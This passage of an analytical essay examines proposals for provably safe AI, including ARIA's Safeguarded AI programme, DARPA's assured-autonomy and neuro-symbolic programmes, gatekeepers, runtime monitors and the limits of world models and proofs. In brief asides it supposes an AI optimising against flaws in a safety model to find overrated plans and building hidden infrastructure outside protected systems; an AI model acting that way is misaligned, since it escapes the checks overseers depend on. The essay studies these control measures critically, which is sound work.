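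Dalrymple and colleagues give a related formula for plans with many steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a million and one step a second, this bound is about 92% after a day and 7% after a month. The real chance of success could be much higher, because many errors in the model would do no harm, but by then the proof guarantees little. Ammann proposes approving plans for short periods and switching to a backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture, if the next proof does not arrive in time. Fresh measurements can then correct small errors before they build up, although each new period has its own risk.

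The value of δ must also hold for the plan the AI proposes. An AI that searches millions of plans for the one the model scores highest will tend to find plans that the model overrates. The model's accuracy on ordinary plans is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the chosen one. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of the same effect in specifications, where a measure of harm that works well in normal conditions can fail once a powerful system optimises against it.

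### Where a small δ is possible

Testing the whole system is a poor way to establish a very small δ. If N runs all go as the model predicts, engineers can be about 95% confident that departures from the model happen in fewer than 3 runs in N. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million runs without a departure, and that record would show that the plant was safe even without a proof.

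An engineered plant offers a better way, because engineers can study its parts separately. The wiring limits the heater's power, physical laws relate that power to the rise in temperature, and a fuse can cut the current if the switch sticks. If the switch and the fuse each fail independently once in 10,000 runs, both will fail together once in 100 million runs. Engineers can also redesign the plant to make it easier to model, for instance by fitting a weaker heater.

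Human behavior has no specified limit comparable to a machine's maximum power rating, and it changes in response to the systems around it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might become more aggressive after getting used to autonomous cars, which would invalidate a safety record from before the change. On the open internet, other people's software changes constantly, and attackers look for situations that the model left out. A model of human behavior or the internet could be accurate on average and still give no useful limit on the probability of a rare disaster.

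The best-known critique of these proposals, Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that people can at best prove things about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. Engineers used a formal tool to check the design of an onboard computer that helped NASA's Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The check did not cover physical faults such as a broken transistor, or the landing itself. Dickson cites one analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

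Dickson also points out that proofs of physical safety would be very valuable even without advanced AI, so if they were practical, somebody would already be selling drones that provably cannot crash. Omohundro replied that formal methods had been rare because they took so much skilled labour, which AI would soon supply. That explains the scarcity of verified software better than that of verified drones, because proving a drone safe also requires a model of wind, birds and worn propellers.

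Biology is even harder to simulate. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of a single cell's life, and the researchers had chosen that cell for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects would mean simulating all of them for years. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that such proposals would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

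The two sides also disagree about how far basic physics can help. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's concern that a proof about a real system could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Omohundro considers this unlikely, because the known laws already cover everything in ordinary human experience. But a commenter on Dickson's essay objected that people who knew only those laws could not work out how water freezes under pressure. In practice, scientists rely on experiments at each scale to learn which simplifications work. So even if the laws are complete, δ for a plant or a cell depends mostly on those experiments.

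### Conservative models and narrow tasks

Ammann's main reply is that a model can be imprecise and still be correct. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 45. Researchers call a model a sound overapproximation if it allows everything that could really happen, along with some things that could not. The gap δ disappears for such a model, because a plan that is safe in every case the model allows is also safe in reality.

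The vat's model works this way, but a more cautious model can make the gatekeeper reject useful plans. If engineers were less sure about the heater and allowed for a rise of up to 5 degrees a minute, the highest possible temperature after 8 minutes would be 80 + 8 × 5 = 120 degrees, and the gatekeeper would reject the plan. With enough uncertainty, it would reject every plan. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's essay, called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build sound models that still allow useful actions. That seems too strong for vats, brakes and aircraft near the ground, because engineers have built such models for them. Another commenter raised human psychology, and nobody in the discussion described such a model for it.

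Ammann suggests that we could guarantee a virus cannot infect people without predicting a whole illness, by showing that none of its proteins can get it through the membrane of a human cell. A computer would model each pair of viral and human proteins in a tiny patch of membrane. Ammann accepts that this test is beyond current capabilities. It would also wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells, and it might miss other ways for DNA to do harm. Dickson mentions that somebody could insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell.

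Omohundro proposes a simpler safeguard for DNA synthesis machines. A biosafety board would list the sequences that are safe to make, and the gatekeeper would block everything else. This check is easy to specify and prove correct. The proof would not require simulating the human body and would depend mainly on the machine's hardware and its resistance to tampering. It would not show that the listed sequences were safe. The board would still have to determine that, and researchers could not make a new sequence until the board approved it.

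Both replies reduce what the proof has to cover. Ammann accepts this and does not recommend the approach for chatbots, because language is too open to specify safety formally. She thinks it suits electrical grids and supply chains, and expects many narrow applications to have broad coverage together. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is necessary. This is a fair criticism of the overall case, even if each application is sound, because a gatekeeper for a power grid does not limit what an AI system persuades its users to believe.

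He also thought that a runtime monitor would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That is true of an unconditional guarantee, but the proposed guarantees hold only if the world model is right. If a monitor detects the vat heating by 3 degrees a minute, this shows that the model is wrong, and the monitor can switch to the backup before an accident happens.

### Specifying harm to everyone else

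Even a perfect world model would not determine what to forbid. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" has disputed edge cases, and that a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed model of what happens to people who follow it. The specification could be learned from examples of human preferences, but different sets of preferences can produce the same behaviour, so even unlimited data may not identify the right one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most other approaches to AI safety also have to define what the system should do, and that people can at least examine an explicit definition.

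Another commenter on Dickson's essay showed that the problem arises even in a world made entirely of software. A programmer can prove that a program never overruns its memory, because this concerns only the program. But an old database server somewhere on the internet might crash after a certain series of ordinary requests. To prove that the program is harmless to others, the programmer would need to know about that fault and every other fault in every system the program might contact.

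Omohundro proposed protecting the server instead. If its owners prove that no series of requests can crash it, nobody has to prove anything about the programs that send them. This turns an impossible specification into a manageable one, and it works against human attackers too. But every important system would need its own proof, and the old ones would remain vulnerable during the transition. An AI system could also act outside the protected infrastructure, for example by building hidden infrastructure of its own. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. His long-term designs require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure.

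Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. One of his results is that the problem of a system verifying the meaning of its own outputs is NP-complete even in simplified forms. Like the hardness results for neural networks and rule extraction, this one concerns the worst case. Omohundro's general answer to such results is that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so they do not need to verify arbitrary ones. This addresses the computational difficulty but not the difficulty of specifying correct behaviour, since a system that is easy to verify can still have the wrong specification.

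### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper, was its original director. Ammann succeeded him in 2026 and published a revised plan that May, also called *Safeguarded AI*. According to her, the original plan of early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

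The programme had three parts. The first would create languages and software for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. The second would train AI systems to use these tools, and the third would demonstrate the results in real industries. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams across the UK had won funding for the demonstrations. A team working on the supply of medicines interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the supply chain.

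ARIA cancelled the training part in late 2025, shortly before applications for the main funding were due to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. General-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire the necessary skills without ARIA's help. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for training to the tools.

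It then cancelled the second round of demonstrations with physical systems, let the first-round projects finish, and made cybersecurity the priority. Dalrymple had already proposed a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

Progress in AI had also undermined the political part of the plan. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the demonstrations were meant to offer a much safer alternative to general-purpose chatbots. This assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous models openly available, which ARIA concluded had proved false. No one can force a model that is free to download to send its plans through a gatekeeper. Ammann adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

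The programme had therefore moved from containing powerful AI towards protecting the systems it might attack. This goal is less ambitious but much better suited to proofs, because the world model of a firewall consists mainly of the rules of a programming language, the behaviour of a processor and a list of what an attacker can do. There is a precedent in HACMS, a programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA funded formally verified software for real vehicles, including a helicopter that could carry people. Ammann reports that the verified components, such as the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers.

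By December 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets included code that runs on millions of Android devices and software that confines AI agents. ARIA was accepting further applications, with awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. An earlier call had a separate track for teams trying to break the verified components, which is a good way to find false assumptions in a proof. Several of the theory projects had closed and others were continuing. ARIA had not yet presented a physical system running under the kind of quantitative guarantee it originally planned to demonstrate. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

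### What better machine proof changes

In 2024 Omohundro relayed a forecast that AI would prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026. The Lean-checked proofs of famous conjectures in late 2026 went well beyond that forecast, which sceptics had had reason to doubt. The proofs strongly support two premises of the proposals: that AI can find very difficult proofs, and that people can rely on those proofs without trusting or understanding the AI. Dickson's doubts about near-term guarantees now have to rest on the models and specifications, because obtaining proofs is much less of an obstacle.

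Verified software has probably become cheaper to produce as well, though the evidence is thinner. In *High Voltage*, the software company Galois expects AI to cut the time needed to verify a program from person-years to person-days, and it is working with the AI company Math, Inc. to test this on critical infrastructure. Galois is also building better benchmarks with ARIA's support, because existing ones rely too heavily on textbook examples and neglect difficulties such as concurrency and interaction with an operating system. Programmers also have to update a program's proof as they change the code, whereas a mathematical proof is finished once it is correct.

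Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using AI to criticise draft specifications and to find cases in which two candidate rules disagree. For the vat, it might flag 99.9 degrees as a doubtful case if the thermometer can be wrong by half a degree. This makes mistakes easier to find, but a person still has to decide which answer is right. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, and part of ARIA's programme is developing ways for people to audit them.

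Better provers do little to reduce δ. An AI scientist might propose a better model of a cell or a crowd, but checking how closely the model matches the real thing requires measurements, which a proof that starts from the model cannot provide.

Formal proof also does not ensure that anyone will use a gatekeeper. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that organisations may not adopt verified code even when it exists, and says this inertia is likely to last for some time. In his talk, Tegmark proposed a law that would require AGI developers to provide quantitative safety limits before release, much as drug companies must, and would make AGI without them illegal.

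## Why the promise keeps returning

The promise has outlasted many of the systems built to fulfil it. It may return because people need AI they can rely on and the tools for providing it improve each time. It may also return because it attracts funding, because few researchers measure whether it came true, or because its key terms change meaning. More than one of these explanations could be right, but they make different predictions.

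In the 1990s the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente described a cycle in which researchers promise a benefit, funders turn the promise into goals, and the researchers then have to work towards them. Funding comes before results because researchers need it to produce them. Making a promise can also help it come true. Chipmakers planned their products around Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, and this helped to keep the forecast accurate.

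Scholars in this field have noticed that promoters tend to blame a disappointment on the earlier method, which leaves the promise intact for the next one. The promise can return this way without anyone being dishonest, and it may be sound.

### Three DARPA programmes

The US defence research agency DARPA has funded this kind of work under several names. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* describes a programme for drones, vehicles and other machines with learned components. Engineers would provisionally establish a machine's safety during design, then keep checking it as the machine and its surroundings changed. One team, led by Collins Aerospace, worked on techniques "to guarantee safety in the presence of learning and adaptation".

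DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), the call for proposals for a later programme, lists what Assured Autonomy produced: verification tools, monitors that detect when a learned component departs from what engineers expect, and a framework for building safety cases. The verification tools made it easier to find a network's faults, but engineers could repair a fault only by retraining the network, which might not remove it. The monitors kept machines safe, but they switched to the backup so often that a machine might not complete its mission. For example, a drone might not finish a search if it turned back whenever its camera picked up something unfamiliar.

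DARPA was recruiting teams for ANSR at the time, so it had a reason to stress what was missing. Its diagnosis is still plausible, because Simplex backup controllers and NASA's limiter for the F-15 could also be too conservative.

ANSR's solution was to combine rules and networks more deeply. In its final demonstration, a live exercise, a drone was to survey a crowded city without a human pilot. DARPA wanted roughly a tenfold improvement over existing systems, and wanted performance to drop by less than 5% when a separate team changed the scene to confuse the drone. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) gives budget figures for ANSR totaling about $47 million for fiscal years 2023 to 2026.

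The most detailed result comes from a simulated neighbourhood in which a drone had five minutes to find particular cars, such as a red SUV. In *NEUSIS*, Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2024) reported that their hybrid found 61.8% of the cars, while a baseline built from existing components found 29.6%. The hybrid's final report of the cars' locations had an F1 score of 52.1, compared with 4.4 for the baseline.

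These are large gains in searching, but they do not show how the drone would behave outside the test conditions, or that it would always stay out of forbidden zones. The baseline also used a symbolic planner, so the test did not compare a hybrid with a purely neural system. Part of the improvement came from better geometry, in a component that Cai and colleagues classify as symbolic. In a separate comparison, the F1 score rose from 5.4 to 25.3 when the program located a car from all its visible points instead of from the centre of a box drawn around it.

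ANSR was originally scheduled to run until January 2027, with its last fifteen months spent on the live demonstration. DARPA presented the next programme, CLARA, in February 2026, eleven months before ANSR was due to end. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, promised to put machine learning on a "logic-based" footing and argued that adding separate reasoning components was not enough. The main illustration of how to combine learning and reasoning was DeepProbLog's digit-adding program from 2018.

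This sequence fits the sociologists' account well. DARPA used Assured Autonomy's shortcomings to justify ANSR, and it began recruiting for CLARA before ANSR was due to finish. The same research groups can also move from one programme to the next. *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* lists $2.02 million in funding for SRI, and SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* lists $5.4 million. But a funder that learned from each attempt might do the same, because overlapping programmes save time and experienced teams are often the best ones to continue the work.

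People can treat the funding itself as evidence for the promise. DARPA was funding ANSR to find out whether its method worked, but two assessments based their confidence in the method partly on that funding. Forecast International took ANSR's existence as a sign that confidence in purely neural systems was unfounded, and called the success of techniques like ANSR's "merely a question of when, and by whom". *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (2024) predicted that ANSR could "revolutionize" military AI, while acknowledging that it was still in its early stages.

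### The promise in a factory

Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*, from November 2026, shows how people word the promise now. The US Department of Energy is funding the project through its Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Neural networks will look for defects in photographs of welds, and a knowledge graph, a web of facts and rules, will trace their likely causes. For example, if a weld contains gas bubbles, the system might explain that the electrode was moving too fast and suggest a slower speed. A welder will decide whether to follow the advice.

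Much of this was already familiar in the 1970s, including the ability to explain a recommendation and the plan to let experts add rules as they learn them. The network that inspects the welds is new, and it removes a limitation of MYCIN, which relied on doctors to type in what they had observed. But as in other neuro-symbolic programs, the explanation cannot show whether the network was right about the bubbles.

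The researchers chose a small Pennsylvania company and General Motors as test sites, and expect that a system that works at both should work for manufacturers of any size. Success at both would not show this, because the small company will use the system to inspect welds and General Motors will use it to reorganise an assembly line. The researchers also plan to measure factories' energy use before and after they adopt the tools, which is a useful test of one benefit but will not show whether engineers are right to trust the explanations. They have not reported results yet.

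### What researchers measure

A promise can also survive because nobody collects the evidence that would count against it. Michel--Delétie and Sarker, in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, searched more than 10,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2021 and 2022 for neuro-symbolic work whose central aim was trustworthiness. They found 54 papers:

| Property studied | Papers |
|---|---|
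| Interpretability | 52 |
| Fairness | 1 |
| Safety | 1 |
| Privacy | 0 |

The table shows that the literature about trust was almost entirely about whether people can understand a system. Michel--Delétie and Sarker left out papers mainly about robustness, because these are hard to separate from papers about performance in general, so the table is not evidence that researchers neglected robustness. They add that researchers generally judge for themselves how interpretable their systems are. A developer who finds a set of rules readable can report success without testing whether the rules help anyone catch a mistake.

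The larger review of symbolic methods by Stan and colleagues likewise found few tests on people. CLARA may not change this much. It defines assurance partly as "strong explainability to humans", and an applicant asked whether logical proofs would be enough to establish that, or whether teams should plan for the ethical review that studies on people require. DARPA replied in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) that it did not expect teams other than the independent evaluators to need such a review. The evaluators could still run such studies, but the people who design the explanations would not have to.

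Failures are also harder to find in print than successes. Writing about expert systems, Preece remarked that people do not advertise their failures, and researchers in any field have the same incentive when they choose what to publish. Missing feedback explains why the claim about readability has changed so little since MYCIN, but it explains much less about network verification, where an annual competition counts wrong answers, or about Lean, which rejects an invalid proof immediately.

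### What counts as neuro-symbolic

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call the field a "broad church". They include AlphaProof, language models that run computer code, and a ChatGPT extension that looked up facts in the Wolfram Alpha knowledge engine. They also consider AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, in the spirit of the field because its designers built in knowledge about geometry.

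Chiatti and colleagues go further, writing that the symbolic component can be "any computer program". Their scale for reasoning also covers systems that contain knowledge only implicitly, in the design of the network. For example, most image classifiers have a built-in assumption that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture.

Broad definitions of "neuro-symbolic" make the promise hard to refute. Suppose the claim is that AI can be trusted with arithmetic only if it is neuro-symbolic. A chatbot that gets a long multiplication wrong supports the claim, but so does one that gets it right by running Python, because Python counts as the symbolic component. Even if the chatbot succeeds without Python, an advocate could count knowledge built into the design of its network as the symbolic component.

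Some researchers seem to want a stricter definition of neurosymbolic AI. A 2025 seminar with 34 participants was titled *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*. Michel--Delétie and Sarker included a system in their review only if its symbols played an active part in its work, which excluded systems that merely printed their explanations as graphs.

Chiatti and colleagues aim to compare designs, and they rate a system's reasoning, assurances, communication and learning separately. AlphaProof does very well on assurances, because Lean checks its proofs, but it cannot explain why it proposed a particular intermediate step. Ratings like these make more precise claims possible. Belle and Marcus are also more cautious than their title suggests, and warn that neuro-symbolic AI is not "a magic solution for trustworthiness".

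A testable claim would name the symbolic component, the property it should improve and a comparable system without it. The 2025 study that used Scallop met these conditions, and the hybrids did better in some comparisons and worse in others.

The promised benefit can change as well. ANSR's purpose was trustworthy autonomy, but *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws* (Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) argues for hybrids mainly because they could need less data, computing power and energy. Both people whom DARPA had named as ANSR's manager, Sandeep Neema in 2022 and Alvaro Velasquez in 2023, co-wrote the paper. Hybrids may well need fewer resources, but that would not necessarily make them safer.

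### The VIPER microprocessor

Even the word "proof" can mean different things to different people. In the 1980s a research laboratory of Britain's Ministry of Defence designed VIPER, a microprocessor for systems whose failure could kill people. The designers described it at several levels, from what each instruction should do down to the logic gates. A complete proof must show that each level correctly implements the one above. The laboratory worked through part of this by hand, Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge proved part of it with a theorem prover, and the laboratory relied on systematic simulation for the lowest levels.

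VIPER's promoters presented it as the first commercial microprocessor with a proof that it met its formal specification. Cohn warned that a proof can cover only a description of a chip, not the physical chip, and that the proof of VIPER was incomplete. Two American specialists who reviewed the work for NASA concluded that nobody had formally verified the design, although engineers had checked it extensively. In 1991 Charter Technologies, a small English company that had licensed the technology, sued the ministry for misrepresenting what it had proved. The ministry contested the claim, and Charter went out of business before a court could rule on what counts as a proof.

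The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had predicted with two colleagues in 1987 that such a dispute would reach the courts, traced it to two established standards of proof. Many logicians and computer scientists accept only a chain of formal steps that a machine could check, while most mathematicians accept an argument that convinces other experts. Some people on the ministry's side objected that most of mathematics would be unproved by the stricter standard.

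A designer could therefore call VIPER proved and a logician deny it, both sincerely, while a customer might take the word as a promise that the chip would never fail. In earlier work on missile guidance, MacKenzie had found that people who relied on a technology were often more certain about it than those who produced the evidence. Cohn's warning fits this pattern, as does the difference between Amazon's advertisements for its chatbot checks and its more careful documentation.

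Lean has largely settled this disagreement for the proofs it checks, since they meet the stricter standard. The word "assurance" is still as flexible as "proof" was in 1990. In Assured Autonomy it meant safety and correct operation that engineers keep checking, while in CLARA it means answers that come with a logical proof and an explanation.

### A real need and better tools

The simplest explanation for the promise's return is that the problem remains. DARPA says that military systems have to work in unfamiliar places, often with little training data and limited computing power, and that people must be able to audit them. Aviation regulators and factory engineers have similar needs. People who are accountable for a machine's behaviour need to know more than its average accuracy, regardless of which methods funders currently favour.

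*Neuro-symbolic approaches in artificial intelligence* (Hitzler, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) describes the field as a niche until deep learning's successes caused a sharp rise in interest. The timing fits a real need for trustworthy networks, because more capable networks get more important jobs, but it fits equally well with researchers pursuing funding.

A more informative test is whether later attempts overcame the obstacles that had stopped earlier ones. In network verification they did, since newer tools have settled ACAS Xu questions that Reluplex could not. The Lean-checked proofs of late 2026 are an even clearer example, from mathematics. If the promise were only a way to raise money, there would be no reason to expect such results.

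Some progress also removes the cost of writing facts by hand, which held back expert systems and Cyc. Velasquez and colleagues describe how Amazon uses language models to build a graph of common-sense knowledge, such as who uses a product and why, from customers' behaviour. This is much cheaper, but a model can get facts wrong, so accuracy becomes a more important problem.

Hybrids have also done well in direct comparisons. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, reports a study in which a robot had to solve a block puzzle based on the Tower of Hanoi. A hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks, compared with 34% for the best neural model. With four blocks, which neither had practised, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models never did. Velasquez and colleagues describe a hybrid that trained on 1% as much data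 as the best existing system and predicted the motion of an off-road vehicle equally well. Both tasks follow exact rules, those of a puzzle and those of physics, and hybrids have usually done best on such tasks.

The advantage shrinks when the rules are less exact. In *NEUROSYMLAND* (2026), a hybrid chose drone landing sites in 72 simulated scenes, and 61 of the sites (85%) were safe. The best of the other systems that always chose a site chose 57 safe ones. Another system chose a site in only 63 scenes, but 53 of those sites (84%) were safe, and it typically left more room around the landing point than the hybrid did.

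Funders do not always protect the promise from bad news. DARPA funded a team within ANSR to attack the other teams' safety claims, and ARIA cancelled parts of its own programme and published its reasons. These decisions are hard to explain if the promise serves only to keep research funded.

The wording of the claims also helps to distinguish between the explanations. Researchers who verify networks used to describe their aim as safety, and now typically state which network they checked, over which inputs and within what time limit. Claims become more precise in this way when people keep finding out where they fail. The claim that explanations will make people trust AI for good reasons has not become similarly precise. The principal investigator of the manufacturing project expects it to make the future of manufacturing "different and truly useful", which no experiment could disprove.
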